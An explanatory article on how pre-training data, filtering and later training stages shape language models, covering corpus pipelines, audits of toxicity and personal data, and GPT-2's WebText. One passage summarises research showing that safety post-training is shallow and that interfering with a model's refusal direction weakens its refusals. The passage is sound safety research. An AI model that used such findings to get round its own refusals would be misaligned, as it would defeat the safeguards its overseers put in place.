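# How pre-training data shapes the behaviour of fine-tuned language models

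## What are pre-training, fine-tuning and preference learning?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Current models are neural networks, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set in two broad phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, the pre-training corpus, most of which comes from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a news story or a recipe but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then uses far less data to turn the base model into a chatbot or an agent. "Fine-tuning" is an older and looser name for post-training. Preference learning is a form of post-training that uses judgments of which response is better.

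People who use a chatbot see the behaviour that post-training was meant to produce. But the model was trained on nearly all of its text before post-training, and most of that text was not written with a chatbot in mind.

### Predicting the next token

Pre-training has one objective. The network goes through the corpus token by token, and at each position it pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If $q$ is the model's probability and the text has $T$ tokens, the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

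$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Take the sentence "The nurse washed her hands." and treat each word, and the full stop, as one token. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| nurse | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| washed | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| her | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| hands | 0.80 | 0.22 |
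| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The penalties add up to 14.95, so the loss is about 2.49 per token. The largest share, about 42%, comes from "nurse", which hardly anyone could have guessed, and very little comes from "hands". After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is why developers can use trillions of tokens. As a real example, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a loss of roughly 1.7 after training on 7.1 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct next token.

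### Why the model reproduces the frequencies of its corpus

Suppose that in the corpus "The nurse washed" is followed by "her" 70% of the time and "his" the other 30%. If a model gives "her" probability $q$ and "his" probability $1-q$, its average loss is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$. This is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. It rises to 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and to 0.76 at $q = 0.9$. The loss is therefore higher for a model that is either less or more stereotyped than its corpus.

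The general version is a short identity, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) states as

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the corpus and $H(p,q)$ is the cross-entropy. The term $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text, which training cannot change. Training can reduce the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus and is zero only when the two match. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for text that does occur approaches zero, which is why *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage. Training therefore pushes the model to give all text in the corpus, including rare and unpleasant text, probability in line with its frequency.

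Real base models show this matching on at least some tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pre-trained model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The paper's explanation is that if simply rescaling a model's probabilities would lower its loss, the model needs more training. Post-training optimises other objectives, so calibration can get worse.

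The guarantee covers only one token at a time, following real text. When a model generates a long passage, it builds on its own output, and small errors accumulate, so the passage can drift away from text typical of the corpus. The frequencies are also those of the corpus and not of the world, so learning to predict a false sentence that thousands of pages repeat lowers the loss as much as learning to predict an equally common true one.

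### Why it must work out what kind of document it has

Frequencies depend on context, and the kind of document is a large part of that context. The Olmo 3 models, a fully open pair from the Allen Institute for AI, were pre-trained on several kinds. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that 76% of the tokens come from general web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from program code. The rest come from mathematical pages, LaTeX papers and encyclopedias.

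Suppose a phrase occurs equally often in scientific papers and in forum posts, and a certain word follows it 90% of the time in papers but only 10% of the time in posts. A model that can't distinguish the two does best by giving the word a probability of 50%, and its average loss is 0.69. A model that infers the type of document from the earlier text can reduce that to 0.33. Nobody has to program this ability, because training favours whatever lowers the loss, and knowing the type of document lowers it wherever the type affects the next token. The same applies to any other hidden fact that helps prediction, such as the author's age, politics or competence, to the extent that it can be inferred from the text.

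A base model has no single voice because it continues a document in the same style. It follows the opening of a physics paper with more physics, and the opening of an angry comment thread with more angry comments. It may well follow a question with another question, since exam sheets and lists of frequently asked questions look like that. A claim that a model "picked up" an opinion from the web is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of document in which the model produces that opinion.

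### The stages of a training run

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) outlines how large-scale next-token training came first and later systems added supervised learning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in increasingly elaborate pipelines. Olmo 3 is a convenient example for showing how much data each stage uses, since its developers published the data for every stage. The amounts below are for its 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

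| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Next token of general documents | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Next token of a smaller, selected mix | 100 billion tokens per run, two runs merged |
| Long-context extension | Next token, with many long documents | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Next token of example responses | 2.25 million examples, about 45 billion tokens |
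| Preference learning | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own responses | About 105,000 prompts |

Mid-training uses the same loss as pre-training but different text. In Olmo 3, about 6% of the mid-training tokens are instructions with responses, and about 8% are written-out reasoning. The developers included this data to prepare the model for post-training. A current base model has therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, and "pre-training" no longer means training on raw web pages alone. Token counts are also a poor guide to a training stage's influence. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, mid-training added less than 2% to the number of tokens but raised the average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8.

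SFT still uses the cross-entropy loss, usually computed only over the response. It partly teaches format. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, points out that fluency alone doesn't make a helpful assistant, and that SFT teaches the model to follow requests, give a final answer, call tools and keep up a conversation. Olmo 3's example responses were written mostly by other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so some of Olmo's apparent character may come from a different model's corpus.

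Preference learning trains a model on comparisons between responses instead of examples to imitate. In earlier systems, people judged which of several responses was better. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller related model. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse, while a KL penalty discourages large departures from the starting model. Models learn something different from this training than from imitation. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development version, continuing SFT on the better responses lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

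In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it writes itself. Olmo 3 produced eight responses to each prompt. A program scored them by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code, and another language model scored open-ended chat. Training then makes the responses that scored above their group's average more likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

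The order and size of these stages vary. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10 trillion tokens of general pre-training, 1 trillion from the same corpus at a much higher quality threshold, and 0.9 trillion to lengthen the context. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models reports 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training and 1.9 trillion of mid-training for its largest model. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, merged them into one, and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens.

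Even there, pre-training used more than forty times as many tokens as SFT. For Olmo 3 the ratio is more than 100 to 1, and building the base model took over 90% of the compute. But post-training comes last and targets behaviour directly, so a small amount of well-chosen data could in principle override the effects of much more pre-training data. Pre-training's larger share of tokens and compute therefore does not show that the corpus determines how the finished model behaves.

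### Knowledge, representation and tendency

Whether later training overrides the effects of pre-training depends on what those effects are. A model can gain **knowledge** from its pre-training corpus, such as which country Seattle is in. It can also learn a **representation** of a concept, meaning a pattern in its internal activity that separates, for example, abusive text from polite text. And it can acquire a **tendency** to act in a certain way without being asked, such as insulting the user. A model can have the first two without the third, just as a good content moderator needs to understand and recognise slurs but doesn't need to use them.

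*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here that pre-training and post-training have different effects. It compares base and post-trained versions of the same models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To find where a model stores a fact, the researchers ran it on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and on a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They then copied the internal activity from the true run into the false run, one layer and one token at a time, to see where this shifted the model's output from "false" towards "true". In the Llama family, the maps of these locations were almost identical for the base and final models, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying activity from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always shifted the output as well, but copying in the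 other direction often failed, so post-training had added new representations while the old ones stayed usable.

Du and colleagues also looked for a direction that encodes truth by subtracting the model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, but the direction for refusing harmful requests changed. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked when transplanted into the base model, while the base model's had little effect in the post-trained model. The tendency to refuse therefore seems to come largely from post-training, whereas the base model already had a direction for truth. The evidence is limited, because the models were of modest size and judged very simple sentences. The maps are also coarse, since the method sets the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing them.

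A base model can also learn things from its corpus that show in its behaviour only after fine-tuning. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from successive points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B. The base model's performance on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, did not improve with more pre-training, but after fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones. This is one small model, and fine-tuning did not improve performance on other tasks, such as the sentence-completion test HellaSwag.

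Conversely, post-training can suppress a tendency without removing the knowledge behind it, which matters more for safety. This can happen because SFT, preference learning and reinforcement learning all act on the probabilities of outputs. Once an unwanted response is rare enough, there is almost no pressure to change the model's internals further, and the loss does not require the knowledge to be deleted. Lee and colleagues (2024), whose work Du's team summarises, found this pattern when they used DPO to make a model less toxic, that is, less rude or abusive. The components that promoted toxic words were still in place, and the model had learned small adjustments that bypassed them. Refusals can be similarly shallow. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that interfering with the refusal direction makes a model less able to refuse harmful requests, which would be of little use to an attacker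 if post-training had erased the harmful knowledge.

### Same fine-tuning, different corpus

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) write in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that "alignment does not begin from a blank slate", because pre-training has already shaped the model that post-training works on. This is clearly right as a description of the procedure. How much of that shaping is still visible after post-training is an empirical question. Answering it means finding out how two models differ when they have the same fine-tuning but different pre-training corpora.

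Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, as Du and colleagues did, shows what fine-tuning changed but gives little evidence about which pre-training texts were responsible for the rest of the model's behaviour. The direct test is to alter the corpus, train again and repeat the later stages exactly, but this takes a lot of computing. Training the base version of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Many developers can't run the test because they start from published models whose pre-training data they can't see or change. Experimenters therefore tend to use small models or change only the last part of pre-training.

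Researchers also have to decide where to look for a difference. Two fine-tuned models might both answer an ordinary user politely even though only one of them can write fluent abuse. That difference would appear only under an unusual prompt or after further fine-tuning.

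## What is in the web text that models learn from?

Most large pre-training corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, an open archive of pages that the Common Crawl Foundation has collected regularly from the public web since 2008. Developers discard most of this material. They extract the text from each page, detect its language, remove duplicates, filter the text with simple rules, score its quality, remove answers to benchmark tests, and decide how often to use what remains. Each step depends on a judgement about what good text is, and most steps also remove some text unintentionally.

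### What the crawler collects

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. Each crawl captured 2.74 billion pages on average, and about 58% of captures had at least 500 characters of usable text. Most of the usable pages are obscure. In August 2026, the least-linked 99% of domains held about 70% of them. These domains include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

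The most common domains in the web text include Blogspot, Wikipedia and eBay, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The text is unrepresentative even before anyone filters it, because Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, and younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text.

A raw web page is HTML code, in which menus, cookie notices and advertisements surround the text. Common Crawl also supplies plain-text versions, but *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which describes an English corpus from 2020, reports that extracting the text directly from the HTML gave better results. Extraction can also damage the text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter model with public weights, describes a parser that the company wrote because open-source ones often corrupt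 or drop mathematics and code. If a parser drops the equations from a physics page, the model learns only from the remaining text.

Language detection comes next. C4, a widely used corpus from the April 2019 crawl, includes only pages that a classifier gave at least a 99% probability of being in English. Of the usable pages in Common Crawl, 37% contain no English. Reflection kept other languages but gave them only 5% of Beam's training tokens.

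### Removing duplicates

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a current pipeline from Marin, an open project for training language models. Marin starts from 152 open datasets, which contain 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens come from a handful of large datasets that the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European language project derived from Common Crawl and other public archives. By the time a typical web page reaches Marin, another organisation has already extracted and selected it, so Marin inherits that organisation's choices.

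Marin first removes duplicates across all the datasets, cutting 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, or about 8% of the total. The share is much larger for a developer that starts from raw pages. Reflection began with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It then removed near-duplicates, which it found by comparing short overlapping sequences of tokens. This cut another 53% of the tokens in the part of the web data for which it gives figures.

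Duplicates matter because a model learns how often text occurs in its corpus, and every copy counts. In OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, the same notice about registering before logging in occurs 1.8 million times. But people also copy text because they value it, and deduplication removes copies of a much-reprinted speech just as it removes copies of a cookie notice. Reflection accepts some false matches in order to work at this scale. Developers later reintroduce repetition by upsampling the sources they think are best.

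### Rules and word lists

C4's builders dropped lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without these filters. The English part of the crawl held 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 156 billion remain in C4.

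The word list alone removed about 42 billion tokens, a fifth of what the other rules had left. The pages it removed were on average about three times as long as those it kept, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

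Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough, because the model that assigned them was trained on tweets and census data, and some of the gap may come from the kinds of page on which each dialect appears. Still, the removal rate for African American English was nearly seven times the rate for White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English, so a model trained on C4 had very little chance to learn the dialect.

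The list didn't remove all of the abuse. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched C4 for a different set of toxic terms and found them in only 0.01% of documents. A toxicity classifier, which can respond to more than single words, flagged at least one sentence in 5.75% of documents. These figures don't show whether removing toxic text changes how a fine-tuned model behaves.

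Filtering rules written for ordinary prose also work badly on technical text, since a line of code rarely ends in a full stop. Reflection ran the standard rules, which many developers apply early in their pipelines, over the technical web pages it had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion in total. Reflection therefore sorts pages by subject first and writes separate rules for each subject.

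### Scoring quality

To choose its rules, Reflection had a language model score a sample of pages from 0 to 4, following a handwritten prompt. It then calculated an efficiency for each candidate rule:

$$e = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{q}_{\text{before}}}{r}$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average score per token and $r$ is the fraction of tokens that the rule removes. If the average starts at 1.5, a rule that raises it to 1.7 by removing 20% of the tokens has an efficiency of 1.0, and one that raises it to 1.8 by removing 60% has an efficiency of 0.5. Removing pages at random has an average efficiency of zero. Reflection's staff looked at the pages that the leading candidate rules would remove, picked a rule, and repeated the process until further rules removed too much text for the improvement they brought.

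After the rules are applied, quality classifiers score every page. These are small models trained on labelled examples. Reflection trained its main classifier on several hundred thousand pages that a strong language model had judged. The table shows how many trillions of tokens remain after each step, excluding pages in other languages.

| Web text | After exact copies removed | After near-duplicates removed | After rules | After classifier | Share left |
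|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | not used | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Science and technology | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |

Only about one token in fifteen of general English text passes the quality filter, so the prompt given to the judging model strongly affects what is kept. Developers also define quality quite differently. Reflection compared its classifier with two popular open ones. One comes from DCLM, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, and the other from FineWeb-Edu, the part of Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus selected for educational value. The test used a small set of pages that Reflection had picked to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured how often a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, where guessing gives 0.5. DCLM's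 classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection's 0.91.

Reflection's classifier leads partly because Reflection also decided which pages counted as good. Its training experiments are better evidence. Models trained on text ranked by its classifier were 1.35 times as compute-efficient as models trained on text ranked by DCLM's, judged by how well they predicted a separate set of web pages. This comparison still depends on which pages Reflection chose for the models to predict. When developers call a corpus "high-quality", it has passed one particular test. A page about taboo subjects might pass one developer's test and fail another's.

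### Removing benchmark answers

Researchers often put their tests online, where crawlers pick them up. A model that has seen the test questions can get a high score from memory. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the questions from 82 test sets. For 15 of the test sets, at least one corpus contained 5% or more of the questions. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, contained every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, while the Pile contained about 1% of them. They searched only for the questions, so some of the matching documents may not have the answers.

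Marin removes every document that shares an exact 13-word sequence with a benchmark, which amounts to only 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the total. Reflection removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. Exact matching misses paraphrased questions. It can also remove pages that weren't copied from a test, because many tests take their passages from published text. Dodge and colleagues found more than half of the sentences from one Wikipedia-based test word for word in C4, so a strict filter for that test would presumably delete ordinary encyclopedia articles.

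### Deciding how often to use each kind of text

The Pile relies more on choosing what to include than on filtering the web. It combines 22 sources and repeats the ones considered better, so training covers English Wikipedia three times for each pass through the general web pages. The percentages below are shares of the final corpus, measured in bytes.

| Kind of text | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|
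| Web pages | 28.1% | Common Crawl (18.1%), OpenWebText2 (10.0%) |
| Research | 27.1% | PubMed Central, arXiv, PubMed abstracts, PhilPapers, NIH grant abstracts |
| Books | 15.0% | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 |
| Code and technical questions | 12.7% | GitHub, Stack Exchange |
| Law, patents and parliament | 10.5% | FreeLaw, US patents, EuroParl |
| Conversation and email | 3.8% | Film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, Ubuntu chat, Hacker News, Enron emails |
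| Encyclopedia | 1.5% | English Wikipedia |
| Mathematics problems | 1.2% | DeepMind Mathematics |

Stack Exchange is counted as code here, but Gao and colleagues point out that its questions also cover gardening and Buddhism. They included it in the hope that models would get better at answering questions. Such choices affect which kinds of document a base model can continue well, and this one added text that resembles an assistant's work.

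Marin sets its mixture weights by experiment. It sorts documents into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The team trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the groups, and tested them on benchmarks. They then fitted a regression that predicts the benchmark score of any mixture, and used it to guide the weights for the large run. Marin includes text from below the top quality band because, Held argues, low-quality text is still useful when much of the input a model will receive is messy.

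Using a regression on small models' benchmark scores to weight the training data replaces the builders' taste with a measurement, but choosing the benchmarks is also a judgement. If a subject or style of writing doesn't affect those scores, the regression gives no basis for weighting it more heavily. The final model's kindness or political balance affects the choice of data only if a benchmark tests for it.

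Beam is an example of developers moving away from plain web text. Only 40% of its 23.8 trillion training tokens come from general web pages, while 35% come from code and 24% from science and technology. Only 13.7 trillion of the tokens are distinct, so the model trains on many of them more than once. Reflection kept the 45% of the English web data with the highest quality scores and repeated the best pages about twice.

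### What auditors found in finished corpora

Google's patent archive contributes more tokens to C4, a filtered web corpus, than any other website, but it supplies less than 0.05% of the corpus by Elazar and colleagues' count. The next-largest sources include Wikipedia, newspapers, scientific publishers and a site for stock-market advice. More than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so many of them were probably machine-translated. Others were scanned and contain text-recognition errors. About 51% of a sample of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US, although a server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives.

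Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a bias in UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned version of a model pre-trained on C4. When it had to guess who had done something good or bad, UnifiedQA favoured Jewish people over Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. These results are consistent with the model having learned the bias from C4, but they are correlational, as Dodge and colleagues did not retrain the model on different text.

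Elazar and colleagues ran the same searches on ten corpora. The table shows five of them, with the counts of personal data adjusted for false matches.

| Corpus | Exact duplicates | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Documents flagged by toxicity classifier | Documents with listed toxic terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0% | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 5.8% | 0.01% |
| mC4 (English part) | under 0.1% | 201 million | 4.1 billion | 6.1% | 0.2% |
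| OSCAR | 38% | 63 million | 107 million | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| The Pile | 66% | 20 million | 38 million | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 35 million | 70 million | 10.3% | 7.9% |

Some of these figures overstate the problem. Most of the Pile's duplicates were added deliberately through upsampling, and many of the phone numbers belong to businesses and public offices. Longer documents are more likely to be counted as toxic, because one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole document. That may be why two collections of academic papers had the highest rates of listed toxic terms, at about 17%. The classifier flagged the largest share of documents in OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, at 16.5%. Personal data is a more serious problem, because models can memorise and reproduce it, and the search covered only three types with a standard format.

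### How much better corpora have improved models

All this work on data has improved models, at least small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public corpus and a public model recipe (the network's design and training method) from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of corpus and recipe and compared their scores on ten benchmarks. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, and the newest included UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

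With a budget of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, newer corpora cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and improved recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The experiment was tiny by current standards. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 100,000 times as much compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Han suggest that filtering may matter less for large models. Their reasons are that large models have room to learn from mediocre text too, and that they would have to repeat a small, strictly filtered corpus many times. They also point out that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a small test can't show.

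Another weakness is that the benchmarks are fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and developers have spent years selecting text that raises scores on tests like these. So some of the factor of 12 may come from corpora that suit the tests better. The result is good evidence that the choice of text strongly affects what a small base model can do. It doesn't show how the text affects the model's manners or opinions, or what remains after post-training.

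### AI-written pages and unpublished corpora

Web text increasingly includes the output of earlier language models. Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. They estimate that about 24% of usable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

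Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure, though it uses one of the same detectors. About 10% of a sample of English pages from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI authorship (The Next Web, *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, 2026). Much of the gap is probably because Visokay and colleagues include text that a person wrote and AI edited, and leave out very short pages. Pew also found that the share was above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew, and those may not be typical.

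Neither figure measures the share of AI text in a training set. A quality classifier might raise that share by giving fluent AI prose high scores, while selecting well-linked sites would lower it, because the share was only about 12% on the most central domains. Developers also add AI text deliberately. For Beam's mid-training, for example, Reflection used other companies' open models to turn papers and textbooks into tutorials and exercises.

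For most leading models, outsiders can't find out how much AI text the corpus contains, which pages the filters removed or how often the model saw each source. *FindMyText* (2026) says that commercial developers are reluctant to disclose their data partly because of legal concerns, and that the EU's AI Act may force them to reveal more. A description like Reflection's gives totals and thresholds, more than many developers offer, but nobody can use it to look up a particular page.

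Even a published corpus is hard to check, because processing changes the text. Elazar and colleagues found no exact matches between S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of the same collection, because the two format the papers differently.

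## How was GPT-2 trained, and what did it pick up from its data?

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The company never published the training corpus, but outside researchers later searched the corpus for abusive text, making GPT-2 an early case in which people could compare a well-known model's output with its training data. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, but people still download its smallest version about 10 million times a month, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card. It is purely a base model, as OpenAI only later experimented with tuning it to human preferences.

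### Letting Reddit choose the pages

Common Crawl was the obvious source of text for GPT-2, but much of it was unintelligible, according to OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019). An earlier team had dealt with this by keeping only the pages most similar to its benchmark. OpenAI didn't want to decide in advance which tasks the model would be good at, so it relied on votes from Reddit, a site where users post links. It collected every outbound link from posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), on the theory that other users had found the page interesting, educational or funny.

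This gave 45 million links. OpenAI extracted the text from the HTML with two existing programs, then removed duplicates and pages that were not in English. It left out links posted after December 2017. It also removed all of Wikipedia, because many test sets use Wikipedia text and the overlap would have made the results hard to interpret. Slightly over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40 GB of text, or about 5,000 characters each. OpenAI called the result WebText. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, some of the cleaning rules remain unknown.

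The karma rule favoured pages that Reddit voters liked. These voters were predominantly young men, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*. They decided which news stories, hobbies and arguments were included, though other people wrote most of the pages. A link needed only three karma, so a handful of people in a small subreddit could get a page in, even if the subreddit was an extremist one. GPT-2 did better on popular topics. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, and could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones.

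Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University built OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, and removed near-duplicates, pages in other languages and documents shorter than 128 tokens. This left 38 GB of text, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021).

OpenWebText, the replica of GPT-2's training corpus WebText, has about as many documents as the original, but most of them are different. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared the two corpora by breaking each document into overlapping strings of five characters. They counted two documents as the same if the shared strings made up at least 90% of all the distinct strings in the pair. They found that 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29%, also appear in OpenWebText.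 The real overlap is probably higher, because two programs can extract the same page differently, but the two corpora also cover different periods. Findings about OpenWebText are therefore only an approximate guide to GPT-2's training data.

### From bytes to a trained network

GPT-2's tokens come from byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single symbols, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in the text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. "t" and "h" soon become "th", and then "the", so a common word ends up as one token while a rare word stays in several pieces. OpenAI started from the 256 possible byte values, so the model can represent any text, and built up a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Starting from Unicode characters would have required more than 130,000 basic symbols. OpenAI also blocked most merges between letters and punctuation, because they were using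 up vocabulary on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?".

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier positions into each position, and a small network then processes each position separately. A mask blocks information from later positions, so the model can't use the token it is being trained to predict. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask makes it possible to train the model on every position in a sequence in one pass. GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens of context, and each batch had 512 sequences, so a single update could use about 524,000 predictions.

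| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

In its paper, OpenAI calls only the largest of the four models GPT-2, but most people now use the name for all of them. Hugging Face lists the smallest as having 124 million parameters.

GPT-2's design largely follows GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, with changes that suit deeper networks. Each layer adds its output to a running total. If $N$ additions are independent and have similar variance, the variance of the total grows in proportion to $N$, so its typical size grows with $\sqrt{N}$. OpenAI therefore multiplied the starting weights of these layers by $1/\sqrt{N}$, which keeps the total at about the same size regardless of depth. It also moved the step that rescales the numbers to the start of each part of a layer, and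 added another such step near the end of the network.

GPT-1 learned from very different text. Its corpus, BooksCorpus, had over 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT 1* quotes the developers as saying they used it because its long stretches of continuous text let the model learn to use distant context. GPT-1's context was only 512 tokens.

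OpenAI disclosed less about how it trained GPT-2 than about GPT-1. GPT-1 made 100 passes through its training books, with batches of 64 and a maximum learning rate of 0.00025, according to a summary by the blogger saikrishnaponnam. For GPT-2, OpenAI reported only that it tuned the learning rates by hand, using a held-out 5% of WebText. According to Hugging Face, the larger model trained on 256 of Google's TPU v3 cores, but OpenAI never disclosed for how long. All four GPT-2 models were still improving when training stopped, so each could have learned more from WebText.

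OpenAI at first released only the smallest model, citing the risk that people would use a larger one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It also withheld the training code and the corpus. It released the larger versions in stages, but this delay would work only if the model was hard to copy. *OpenGPT-2* describes an attempt by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues to replicate the largest version using their own corpus.

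### Skills from stray text

GPT-2 could do some things that nobody had trained it to do, such as translating French into English. With a few example pairs in the prompt, it achieved a BLEU score of 11.5, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's result surprised Radford and colleagues because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from its training corpus, WebText. When they ran a language detector on WebText, they found about 10 MB of French, or 0.025% of the corpus. Some of it was in English articles that quoted a French phrase and then translated it, which the filter had missed because it worked on whole pages.

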